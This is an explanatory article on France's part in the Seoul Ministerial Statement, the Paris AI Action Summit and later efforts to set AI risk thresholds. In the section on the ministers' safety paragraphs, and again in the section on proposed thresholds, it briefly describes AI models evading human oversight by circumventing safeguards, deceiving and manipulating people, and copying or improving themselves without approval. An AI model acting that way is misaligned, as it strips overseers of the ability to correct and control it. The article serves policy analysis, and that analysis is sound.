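# France, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris AI Action Summit

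## What France signed in Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is a non-binding text on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed it on 22 May 2024, at the end of the AI Seoul Summit. France was one of the 27 and was due to host the next summit. The ministers planned to identify thresholds for the gravest AI risks and to cooperate on safety testing. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which an AI system needs extra safeguards or may not go ahead. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the French summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. People have argued since then over whether France let those plans drop, and much of that argument depends on what the plans were.

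### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems of their time. Leaders from 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration there, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In her opening remarks, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology minister, announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France would host another in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023).

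Several parts of the Seoul text go back to Bletchley. Britain launched what it called the world's first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some participants suggested developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, perhaps once it had reached certain capability thresholds. This would create "gates" for a model to pass through. Participants did not agree to this at Bletchley, but it went on a list of more ambitious ideas for the South Korean and French summits to take up.

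South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the smaller Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The agenda began to widen beyond safety before France had the chair. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in his opening speech that the Seoul summit would cover innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. CSIS saw "some merit" in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual.

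### Three sets of promises

Governments and companies issued several documents over the two days, and accounts of the summit sometimes run them together.

On 21 May, before the ministers issued their statement, the leaders of ten countries, including France, and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, nine paragraphs of general principles. They annexed a Statement of Intent on AI safety science, which set out a "shared ambition to develop an international network" to speed up that science. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains both texts in full.

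Also on 21 May, 16 companies made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the key clause, which the post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces, each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. These are the companies' promises, which the leaders only "note" in their Declaration.

The Ministerial Statement followed on 22 May. All ten countries behind the Declaration signed it, and 17 more joined them, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The United States and the United Kingdom signed too. China did not, though it took part in the ministers' session. The official attendance list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 20 governments on it, and China is the only one of them missing from the signatories. (The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada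 wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. The signatory list contradicts this, and so does MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), which reported on the day that China was present but outside the agreements.)

### What the ministers wrote about safety

Six numbered paragraphs of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) deal with safety. In the introductory paragraph, 1.1, the ministers call it "imperative" to guard against the full range of AI risks, and they encourage everyone involved to be transparent and accountable.

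Paragraph 1.2 covers what governments should do. The ministers recognise their role in setting up frameworks, each in its own jurisdiction, to manage the risks of frontier AI. They also recognise an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations (tests by someone other than the developer) of models from their own countries that could pose severe risks. This had some relevance for France, the home of the model developer Mistral, which took part in the summit. The ministers also acknowledge a role, shared with companies, academics and civil society, in identifying thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

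On the natural reading, the last three words of that phrase mean that the ministers intended to judge a model as it would be with its protections off. A model that could give a terrorist real help with a pathogen would cross the threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. The refusals would count as a mitigation, and the threshold would show where a mitigation is needed. The ministers did not say what should happen once a model crosses the threshold, although the companies had promised the day before that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy such a model.

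They did suggest how to assess a model's risks. The criteria "may include":

- what the model can do, what it cannot do, and what it tends to do
- the safeguards around it, and how well they stand up to deliberate attack and manipulation
- the uses and misuses that someone could foresee
- the setting, including any larger system that the model becomes part of
- its reach

The list is open-ended and has no weights or numbers. Anyone who accepts it also accepts that risk depends on more than capability, since the same model could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

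Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 give the two examples of severe risk that most news reports picked up. In the first, a model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors (people or groups who do not act for a government) in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. In the second, a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The statement does not define frontier AI, and it does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

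The ministers refer only to a model's capability when they discuss weapons, because a human supplies the bad intention, but to a "capability or propensity" when they discuss evading oversight. A tester would therefore have to find out whether a model is inclined to evade oversight as well as whether it can. The ministers add that more empirical data is needed on highly "agentic" models, meaning models that can pursue a task over many steps on their own. Their examples do not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

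In paragraph 1.5 the ministers reaffirm that developers bear a particular responsibility for the safety of their systems. Paragraph 1.6 sets out governments' plans to share best practices and evaluation datasets (the sets of questions and tasks that testers put to a model) and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They would do this through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", wording that allowed countries without an institute to take part. France was not on CSIS's list of governments that had set up or announced an institute by then, which consisted of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, with the EU's AI Office in a similar role.

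Seven further paragraphs cover innovation and inclusivity. The ministers promise small firms and universities easier access to AI resources, encourage low-power chips and efficient data centres, and say that the benefits of AI should reach vulnerable groups and developing countries. France later built on this part. The Paris summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with the public interest, digital divides and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The last two have close counterparts in the Seoul text, but the first does not.

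### Four promises to check

Two of the closing paragraphs, W2 and W3, contain the statement's only deadlines. Together with paragraph 1.6 they yield four promises definite enough for someone to check later:

1. Proposals on the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, ready for consideration before the French summit (W3).
2. Definitions of the model capabilities that could pose severe risks, by the same date (W3).
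3. The final version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, as Bengio's report was by then called, before the French summit (W2).
4. Shared best practices and evaluation datasets, and joint work on guidelines for safety testing (1.6). This one has no deadline, and the sharing is to happen "as appropriate".

Some of these are weaker than promises. The ministers only "look forward to" the scientific report, which an independent group was writing. In W3 they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds and capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". A government could do that without ever adopting a threshold, since it would only have to work with others towards proposals for someone to consider. The ministers do not say who would write the proposals or who would consider them, and it is unclear from the wording whether the proposals also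 had to be considered before the summit.

The UK government described the same paragraph in much firmer terms. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, opens with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI, though the ministers never call the thresholds "shared". A later paragraph is closer to the ministers' text, with countries having "set the ambition of developing proposals". Donelan's quotation is firmer again, describing countries as collaborating "to set thresholds where risks become severe".

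Coverage of the summit reflected both versions. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, under a headline about "red lines", reported that more than two dozen countries had committed to shared thresholds. The law firm Freshfields wrote, more accurately, that they had set an ambition. Someone who read only the first lines of the British release would have expected governments to arrive in Paris with agreed limits, while a careful reader of W3, the text France signed, would have expected something more like a discussion paper.

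### How far the text bound France

Nothing in the statement makes it a treaty. It does not contain the word "shall", has no clause on ratification or entry into force, and sets up no body to check whether anyone follows through. The only legal obligations it mentions are ones states already had under other agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Even as a political text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement is cautious about safety. The ministers write "we are committed" four times: to supporting an environment for AI-driven innovation, to making more AI resources available to researchers, to promoting AI education, and to advancing AI technologies that could help with problems such as climate change and global health. They never use the phrase in the safety paragraphs or in W2 and W3, where they recognise, acknowledge, affirm, plan and aim. The firmest verb there is in W2, where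 they "resolve" to work together on future reports about AI risk. Diplomats choose such words with care, so the difference is probably deliberate. The language France signed was firmer on the subjects it later put forward in Paris than on thresholds.

France took on no extra duty as host of the next summit. The Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions France only in the list of signatories and as the location of that summit. No paragraph gives the host the task of drafting the proposals, collecting them from others or putting them on the agenda. If the proposals never came, all the signatories would share responsibility for the failure, including Britain and South Korea, which chaired the Seoul summit, and India, which went on to co-chair the one in Paris.

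There is still a case for expecting more of France than of, say, Chile. The ministers had tied two deadlines to the French summit instead of a calendar date, so the deadlines would move with the summit. The plan at Bletchley had been for France to host within about a year, which would have meant late 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives the dates as 10 and 11 February 2025, a little under nine months after Seoul. A host also has more say than anyone else over what a summit discusses, so France had influence over the fate of the proposals, though no obligation.

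### Who spoke for France

President Emmanuel Macron took part in the leaders' session on 21 May by video link from the Élysée Palace. France's representative at the ministers' session the next day is harder to identify. The British attendance list gives only countries. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists France among the main participants, also without a name, and no report in English, French or Korean seems to give one. The statement begins "We, the Ministers of", but the French representative may not have been a minister, since Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister and the German he met there was a state secretary.

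On the day of the leaders' session, Macron also spoke to technology executives and politicians at the Élysée. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) reports that he called AI an "existential battle" for France and Europe, on which their ability to create wealth would depend. He named five fronts, which did not include safety: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. At about the same time, French officials told CSIS that AI safety would be only one of five topics at their summit. CSIS took Macron's five fronts as a clue to the agenda and thought that safety might become part of the discussion on governance.

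## Did the Paris summit drop the Seoul promises?

The governments that met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 issued no proposals on risk thresholds, and their joint statement does not mention thresholds. Someone may have written proposals earlier, since the ministers had wanted them before the summit, but the governments did not take up the plan at the meeting they had tied it to. Most of the argument since has been about how much that matters and who is to blame.

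### The summit and its statement

France and India co-chaired the summit at the Grand Palais. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, with around 100 side events over about ten days. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, lists the main programme's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust and had no track of its own. The trust track had its own envoy, Guillaume Poupard, and more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and 30 companies took part in its work, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

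The Paris statement has six numbered paragraphs. Its signatories announce a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. In paragraph 5 of the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they commend the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and add that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The next sentence is about information integrity and transparency. The statement does not mention testing models or use the words "threshold", "frontier" or "severe". The word "risks" appears once, in connection with information integrity.

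Even the phrase about voluntary commitments may not cover the ministers' plan. French officials generally used "voluntary commitments" to mean companies' promises, as Poupard does in the press kit. If the statement uses the phrase the same way, the governments noted the companies' Seoul promises but not their own.

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China is among them, though it had signed neither of the governments' texts in Seoul. So are 21 of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The six missing are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. (A fuller list, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), adds organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.)

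Britain and the United States had different reasons for refusing. A British spokesperson said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The minister responsible for AI told reporters that Britain "didn't quite agree with" parts of it (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). Another minister denied that Britain was just following the Americans (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 2025). The government never became much more specific in public. In April a member of the House of Lords asked which words it had wanted removed, and Lord Vallance, a minister, offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025).

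Accounts of why the United States did not sign the Paris statement come from press reports and commentary. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance, who led the US delegation, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

### The critics' case

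Shakeel Hashim made this complaint most directly in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Hashim wrote that Seoul had secured commitments to develop risk thresholds and capability evaluations, and that Paris was supposed to build on them: "Instead, it ignored them entirely." Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had obtained a 30 January draft of the summit statement and published it the week before the summit. The accompanying article, *Leaked*, quoted the ministers' promise on thresholds and noted that the draft neither discussed thresholds nor set out a way to develop them later. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft also contained nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems.

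The best-known critics had broader complaints. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy (2025) took up the word with approval in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", though his full statement, published by Anthropic, is milder than that phrase suggests. He thanked the French government and welcomed the fact that more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans before the summit. But he wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI.

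Other complaints were about the programme. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than merely deprioritised it. Companies presented their safety frameworks off-site, at sessions that participating organisations had hastily arranged in hotels, and the discussion of Bengio's scientific report took place in a back room. In another RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet added that the official programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Hashim complained of endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups.

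Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations and gave the opening speech. According to Hashim, she dismissed existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) as "science fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that delegates heard the same from the opening address onwards. Her words as reported in China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) are less pointed. She said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI's applications. She also warned of a different risk. Milmo (2025), in *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit*, reports that she called AI's current environmental path unsustainable.

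She does not mention existential risk in either report. Five days earlier she had used the same phrase before the French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, where it meant something like "mysterious and frightening". She said that the more people understand and try out AI, the more they see a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. The record of that session, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), shows that nobody raised thresholds in two hours of questions.

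The critics seem to have been right about Bouverot's views, though a little imprecise about her speech. In an interview shortly before the summit, she said there was "no evidence" at the time of a risk that AI might escape human control, and called the period around Bletchley "a bit of a science fiction moment". Evading human oversight is one of the two examples of severe risk in the text that France signed in Seoul.

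### The organisers' case

Bouverot had explained her plans in July 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the first two summits had done a great job of bringing people together and agreeing voluntary commitments, but at some point you have to stop adding commitments and move to concrete action. Paris would "take stock of what has been agreed" rather than seek more. When the host objected that "voluntary" basically means no one is checking, Bouverot agreed this was a problem. She proposed technical standards, with companies publishing how they measure up to them. This was a fair response to a real weakness, which the Seoul promises shared.

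She also thought the conversation had been too narrow and should not be only for the "happy few". Countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, she said, wanted to know how to get computing power, data and training. She asked what talk of frontier models meant for citizens around the world, and said she would rather discuss detecting cancers or changing education. France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name partly because, in her view, the word makes people dwell on risks and keeps them off "the front foot".

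Some of this rested on an economic argument. Bouverot had co-chaired the French government's AI commission, whose report largely dismissed the risks from frontier models as hype, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The commission suggested that people were using those risks to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the firms that already dominated it, most of them American. Some safety rules can have this effect, but France also stood to benefit from the argument because a French company, Mistral, was competing with those firms.

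Poupard's version of the French position is the most compatible with the Seoul promises. In the press kit, he called safety and security "central to trust", and trust a prerequisite for AI in the public interest. He wrote that Bletchley had started to build a scientific consensus and that it was time for open technical tools and common standards. The Paris summit's deliverables, he wrote, would address how to identify and control serious risks from malicious use, and the summit would take stock of companies' safety commitments. Macron emphasized risk much less. He opened his Grand Palais speech by calling the summit an expression of France's belief in progress, according to the text on Vie publique, a French government information site.

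Some of the summit's defenders had no part in organising it. In an analysis republished by eTrade for all, Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, calls Paris a success because it moved the debate from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. But Diplo acknowledges that, in diplomatic language, to "note" the safety commitments "falls just short of ignoring and far from endorsing, supporting, or encouraging" them. This is very close to Hashim's reading.

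MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was glad to see existential risk dropped because he considered it a distraction from real and urgent dangers. But the first such danger he lists, that AI could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons, is also the first example of severe risk in the Seoul text. His argument supports ignoring runaway AI but not ending work on thresholds for weapons risks, and he wanted government institutes to keep testing models for those risks.

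A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They advised the organisers not to ask for too much, and suggested that locking in old commitments might matter more than strengthening them. Pushing too hard could drive countries away, particularly with a new president arriving in Washington. This advice supports Bouverot's decision not to seek new pledges. It is less useful for defending what happened next, because GovAI wanted Paris to follow up on the companies' frameworks, the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. GovAI did not list thresholds set by governments, so even people who cared a good deal about the Seoul promises seem to have stopped expecting much from that one.

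### Whether the side events count

Some of the strongest evidence that safety work continued in Paris comes from the critics. Campos and Touzet wrote in a RUSI commentary that side events showed a year of progress in research on managing AI risks. CSIS found that the subject was still actively discussed there, described Bengio as "omnipresent", and noted that the French government had organised some of the side events. A panel discussed thresholds on 7 February, three days before the summit opened.

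How far this helps France depends on the promise. A company that had promised to publish a safety framework could do so on its own website, so it mattered little whether it spoke in the Grand Palais or a hotel. Scientists could finish their report without a place on the main stage. The ministers' promise was different because they wanted proposals "for consideration", presumably by governments. A good discussion among researchers could inform that consideration but not replace it.

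The organisers also fell short of their own standard. Bouverot and Poupard had both said that the summit would take stock of existing commitments. CSIS reports that many of the companies had produced the frameworks they promised, yet none presented one at the summit and they used the stage to show off new products. The organisers could have begun taking stock with an hour on the main programme, which would have needed no new pledge or agreement between governments.

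### France's failure or everyone's

All 28 signatories of the Seoul text share the blame for the missing proposals, and many of them approved of what France did instead. The EU's member states had all voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that earlier meetings had laid the groundwork for safety and that action was "exactly what we need right now" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025).

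Britain, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit, can claim to have refused a weak text, but it did not publicly give the missing thresholds as a reason. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Vallance (2025) said that the government had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team and agreed with much of the declaration. Neither Hashim nor the RUSI commentaries name any government whose thresholds proposal France rejected in Paris.

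Still, the hosts chose the subjects for the main programme, and they had official channels that could have handled thresholds. One was Poupard's track, and another was a working group on governance, co-chaired by France and India, in which 29 states met over seven months. The group's brief included safety frameworks, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its job was to map areas of agreement, so it could not have set limits on models, but a short options paper on thresholds would have fit its brief well. France bears most of the responsibility for keeping the subject off the main programme, and a much smaller share for the lack of proposals.

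### How much the American election changed

Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the summit. On the summit's first day, The Times reported that the Americans had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations, as Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts for RUSI. If this is right, the United States would not have supported any text with strong language on loss of control. Thresholds agreed without the United States would also have been much less useful, because most leading developers are American.

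The dates make it hard to put the whole change down to Washington, however. Bouverot had ruled out further commitments and explained the new name by July 2024, four months before the election. In the same month the Carnegie Endowment observed that France was signing declarations about grave AI risks while playing those risks down. The contents of the statement point the same way. The 30 January draft already lacked thresholds, yet it contained several references to the United Nations and to sustainability, and these survived into the final version. If the French were cutting whatever the Americans disliked, they did it very selectively. (They may have given up the safety language first because they valued it least, which would hardly be a defence.)

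Leaving thresholds out did not persuade the Americans to sign. The organisers could not have been sure of this in January, though Bradley had told Transformer before the summit that signing such a draft would not be in the new administration's interests. The countries that did sign could have added a sentence saying that work on thresholds would continue. China might have objected, since it had never agreed to that work, but there is no sign in these accounts that anyone asked it.

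### Whether a broader agenda had to push safety out

Critics disagree about whether the summit's new subjects were themselves a problem. At least two accepted the new subjects but objected to what was missing. Torchio, at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, called Macron's wider ambitions "commendable" but criticized the result for containing no substantial commitments on safety. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, welcomed the energy observatory and thought the public interest platform was promising, but told Transformer that stronger international efforts against systemic risks were needed.

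Ó hÉigeartaigh reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals or to mix extreme risks with inclusion and the race for growth. He expected this to cause confusion, friction between groups with different priorities, and watered-down agreements. He wanted separate channels for security risks, focused narrowly on the most advanced models, partly because the US government might find that easier to accept. Campos and Touzet preferred to keep the summits but run them on two tracks, one for governing frontier AI and one for using AI in the public interest.

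The Paris summit's size probably made agreement harder. CSIS thought consensus was much more difficult to reach among more than 100 countries than among the 30 or so at Bletchley, and many of the newcomers had no frontier developers and little reason to spend time on thresholds. But the Seoul ministers had addressed safety alongside innovation and inclusivity, and in Paris, Poupard had a track, a mandate to look at serious misuse and more than 20 governments to work with. The organisers could have included thresholds, even though the wider agenda left less room for them.

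## What became of the risk thresholds

Eleven months after the Paris summit, there was still no common set of thresholds. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no "single authoritative and universally accepted set" that fit the Seoul ministers' wording. But by then experts had debated what a threshold should look like, twelve companies had published their own frameworks, and the EU had built company thresholds into its rules for the largest models.

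### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for several different things. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define the main kinds roughly as follows:

- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of a harm.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs certain safeguards.
- A red line is an ability that is unacceptable in a model, whatever safeguards surround it.
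- A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

The term "capability threshold" has no settled meaning. Some people use it for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as a response to it. The Seoul ministers had a risk threshold in mind, but anyone applying it to a particular model soon needs a capability threshold as well.

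Governments had already begun to use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Regulators would probably prefer to judge a model by what it can do, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn this only after training the model. They can estimate the computation beforehand. Computation is a poor guide to danger, though, and most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that nobody should rely on it alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

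### Why aviation is hard to copy

Three days before the summit, a panel near Paris discussed whether AI could have a risk threshold similar to aviation's, which is the best known. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran the panel with Britain's AI safety institute and summarised it in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

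Participants saw two obstacles to setting thresholds. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, so their risks are difficult to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there started to discuss thresholds. This is a fair answer to the first obstacle but not to the second, because general-purpose models have far more uses than reactors.

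An example with invented figures shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose governments decide that no AI model may add more than 2 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts guess that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. They also estimate that a new model, with its safeguards off, would triple each group's chance.

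| Situation | Yearly probability of a successful attack | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 in 10,000 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 15 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Model with safeguards that stop nine groups in ten from getting its help | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Without safeguards, the model adds five times the risk that the limit allows, and with them it adds half the allowed amount. If the safeguards stopped only seven groups in ten, the model would add a risk of 3 in 10,000 and exceed the limit, so the decision depends heavily on how well they work. A government whose red line was tripling an attacker's chances would forbid the model in every case.

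Nobody can test a model for a yearly probability, but testers can run a human uplift study, which compares volunteers who have the model's help on a harmless stand-in task with those who do not. To set a pass mark, they have to work backwards from the limit. If the limit allows an extra 2 in 10,000 on top of a starting risk of 5 in 10,000, each group's chance of success may rise by 40%. But if there are really 100 such groups, the starting risk is 50 in 10,000 and the same limit allows a rise of only 4%.

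The model and the test are the same in both cases, but the pass mark is ten times stricter in one because of a guess about how many people want to carry out an attack. The testers also have to judge which steps defeat most attackers, and whether easier access would tempt more people to try. These judgements together make up a risk model. Without one, testers can't work out from a limit on deaths what score should worry them. Several people on the panel raised this problem of translating between risk and capability, and according to the OECD account, approaches to setting thresholds vary because of uncertainty about risk modelling.

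### The survey before the summit

The ministers had not said who would write their proposals. The OECD took up the subject two months after Seoul with a public consultation. It ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, and only 45 people took part. In its announcement, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD cited Seoul first among its reasons for the consultation. It wrote that the 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds", which is firmer than what they signed.

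The expert survey was a larger effort. Schuett and colleagues, who included OECD staff, invited 379 people that autumn, and 166 took part. Respondents gave their views on 98 statements, and the researchers scored their answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56). They were almost as concerned about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving the job to AI companies alone (−1.43) and were mildly against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), preferring panels that would also include academics, civil society and affected people. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, and they wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14), which was roughly what the Seoul ministers had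 in mind.

The experts were much less sure what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold. Their average rating was exactly zero for a strict rule against deploying systems above a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted current estimates of risk. But they agreed that a company should pause if its model exceeds a capability threshold and it cannot provide adequate safeguards (0.83). They were divided, partly by employer, on using compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this, while the rest were clearly in favour.

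Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they left a significant gap by not asking whether thresholds were the right tool. Some respondents volunteered doubts about this, as did members of an OECD expert group who saw preliminary results on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD summary of that meeting, participants thought thresholds made sense where danger rises steeply beyond some value, as with speed limits, but perhaps not elsewhere. Some also distinguished how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement, from how much risk there is, which people can investigate.

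Delegates to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, were welcome at the November meeting. Officials preparing for Paris could therefore have known the main findings three months before the summit. But the full report came out in August 2025, six months after it, and recorded opinions without recommending particular limits.

### The panel and what it left open

The panel of 7 February 2025 was an official side event of the summit, held at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris in Palaiseau. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, refers to the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul. Agnès Delaborde, who chaired the safety working group in the summit's trust track, was one of the two people who introduced the session. The organisers of that track evidently knew about the Seoul plan and could easily consult experts on it.

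The speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the British institute, the nuclear and aviation fields, and a few other organisations. In two hours they found some common ground. Company thresholds tended to cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Participants wanted companies and governments to keep reassessing that list, and some warned of groupthink. They agreed that a threshold is useful only if someone can check a model against it, and that choosing one depends partly on values.

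The organisers did not propose any thresholds, but they listed the questions that remained, including how to measure each type, how to build consensus, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers had also left that last question unanswered in Seoul.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, had wanted governments to go further. In CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, written before the summit, Bengüsu Özcan asked them to agree that the world needs standard thresholds for advanced AI. She also asked them to commit to adopting interim thresholds and revising them over time, defining key terms in the same way, and each setting up a regulator by the end of 2025. The interim thresholds would be qualitative, combining an upper limit on training compute with a short list of warning signs, such as a model's ability to copy itself or improve its own code. The Paris statement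 included neither an agreement that standard thresholds were needed nor a commitment to adopt interim ones.

### Thresholds written by companies

Sixteen companies had a separate deadline, having promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish their own thresholds before the French summit. The UK government had said that the companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate" (France's, in the case of Mistral).

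The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded all 16 companies just after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, summarises the watchdog's findings and reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. No company earned more than a B−, and Mistral was among those that had not fully met the commitments.

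Four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists six that had published nothing of the kind, including Mistral. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

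The published frameworks vary so much that a model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's. On cyberattacks, for example, Jackson and colleagues found that the start-up Magic set one of its thresholds at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Amazon set its threshold at material help to a moderately skilled attacker, without giving a number. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified a threshold.

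Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The researchers acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not only due to a lack of better methods.

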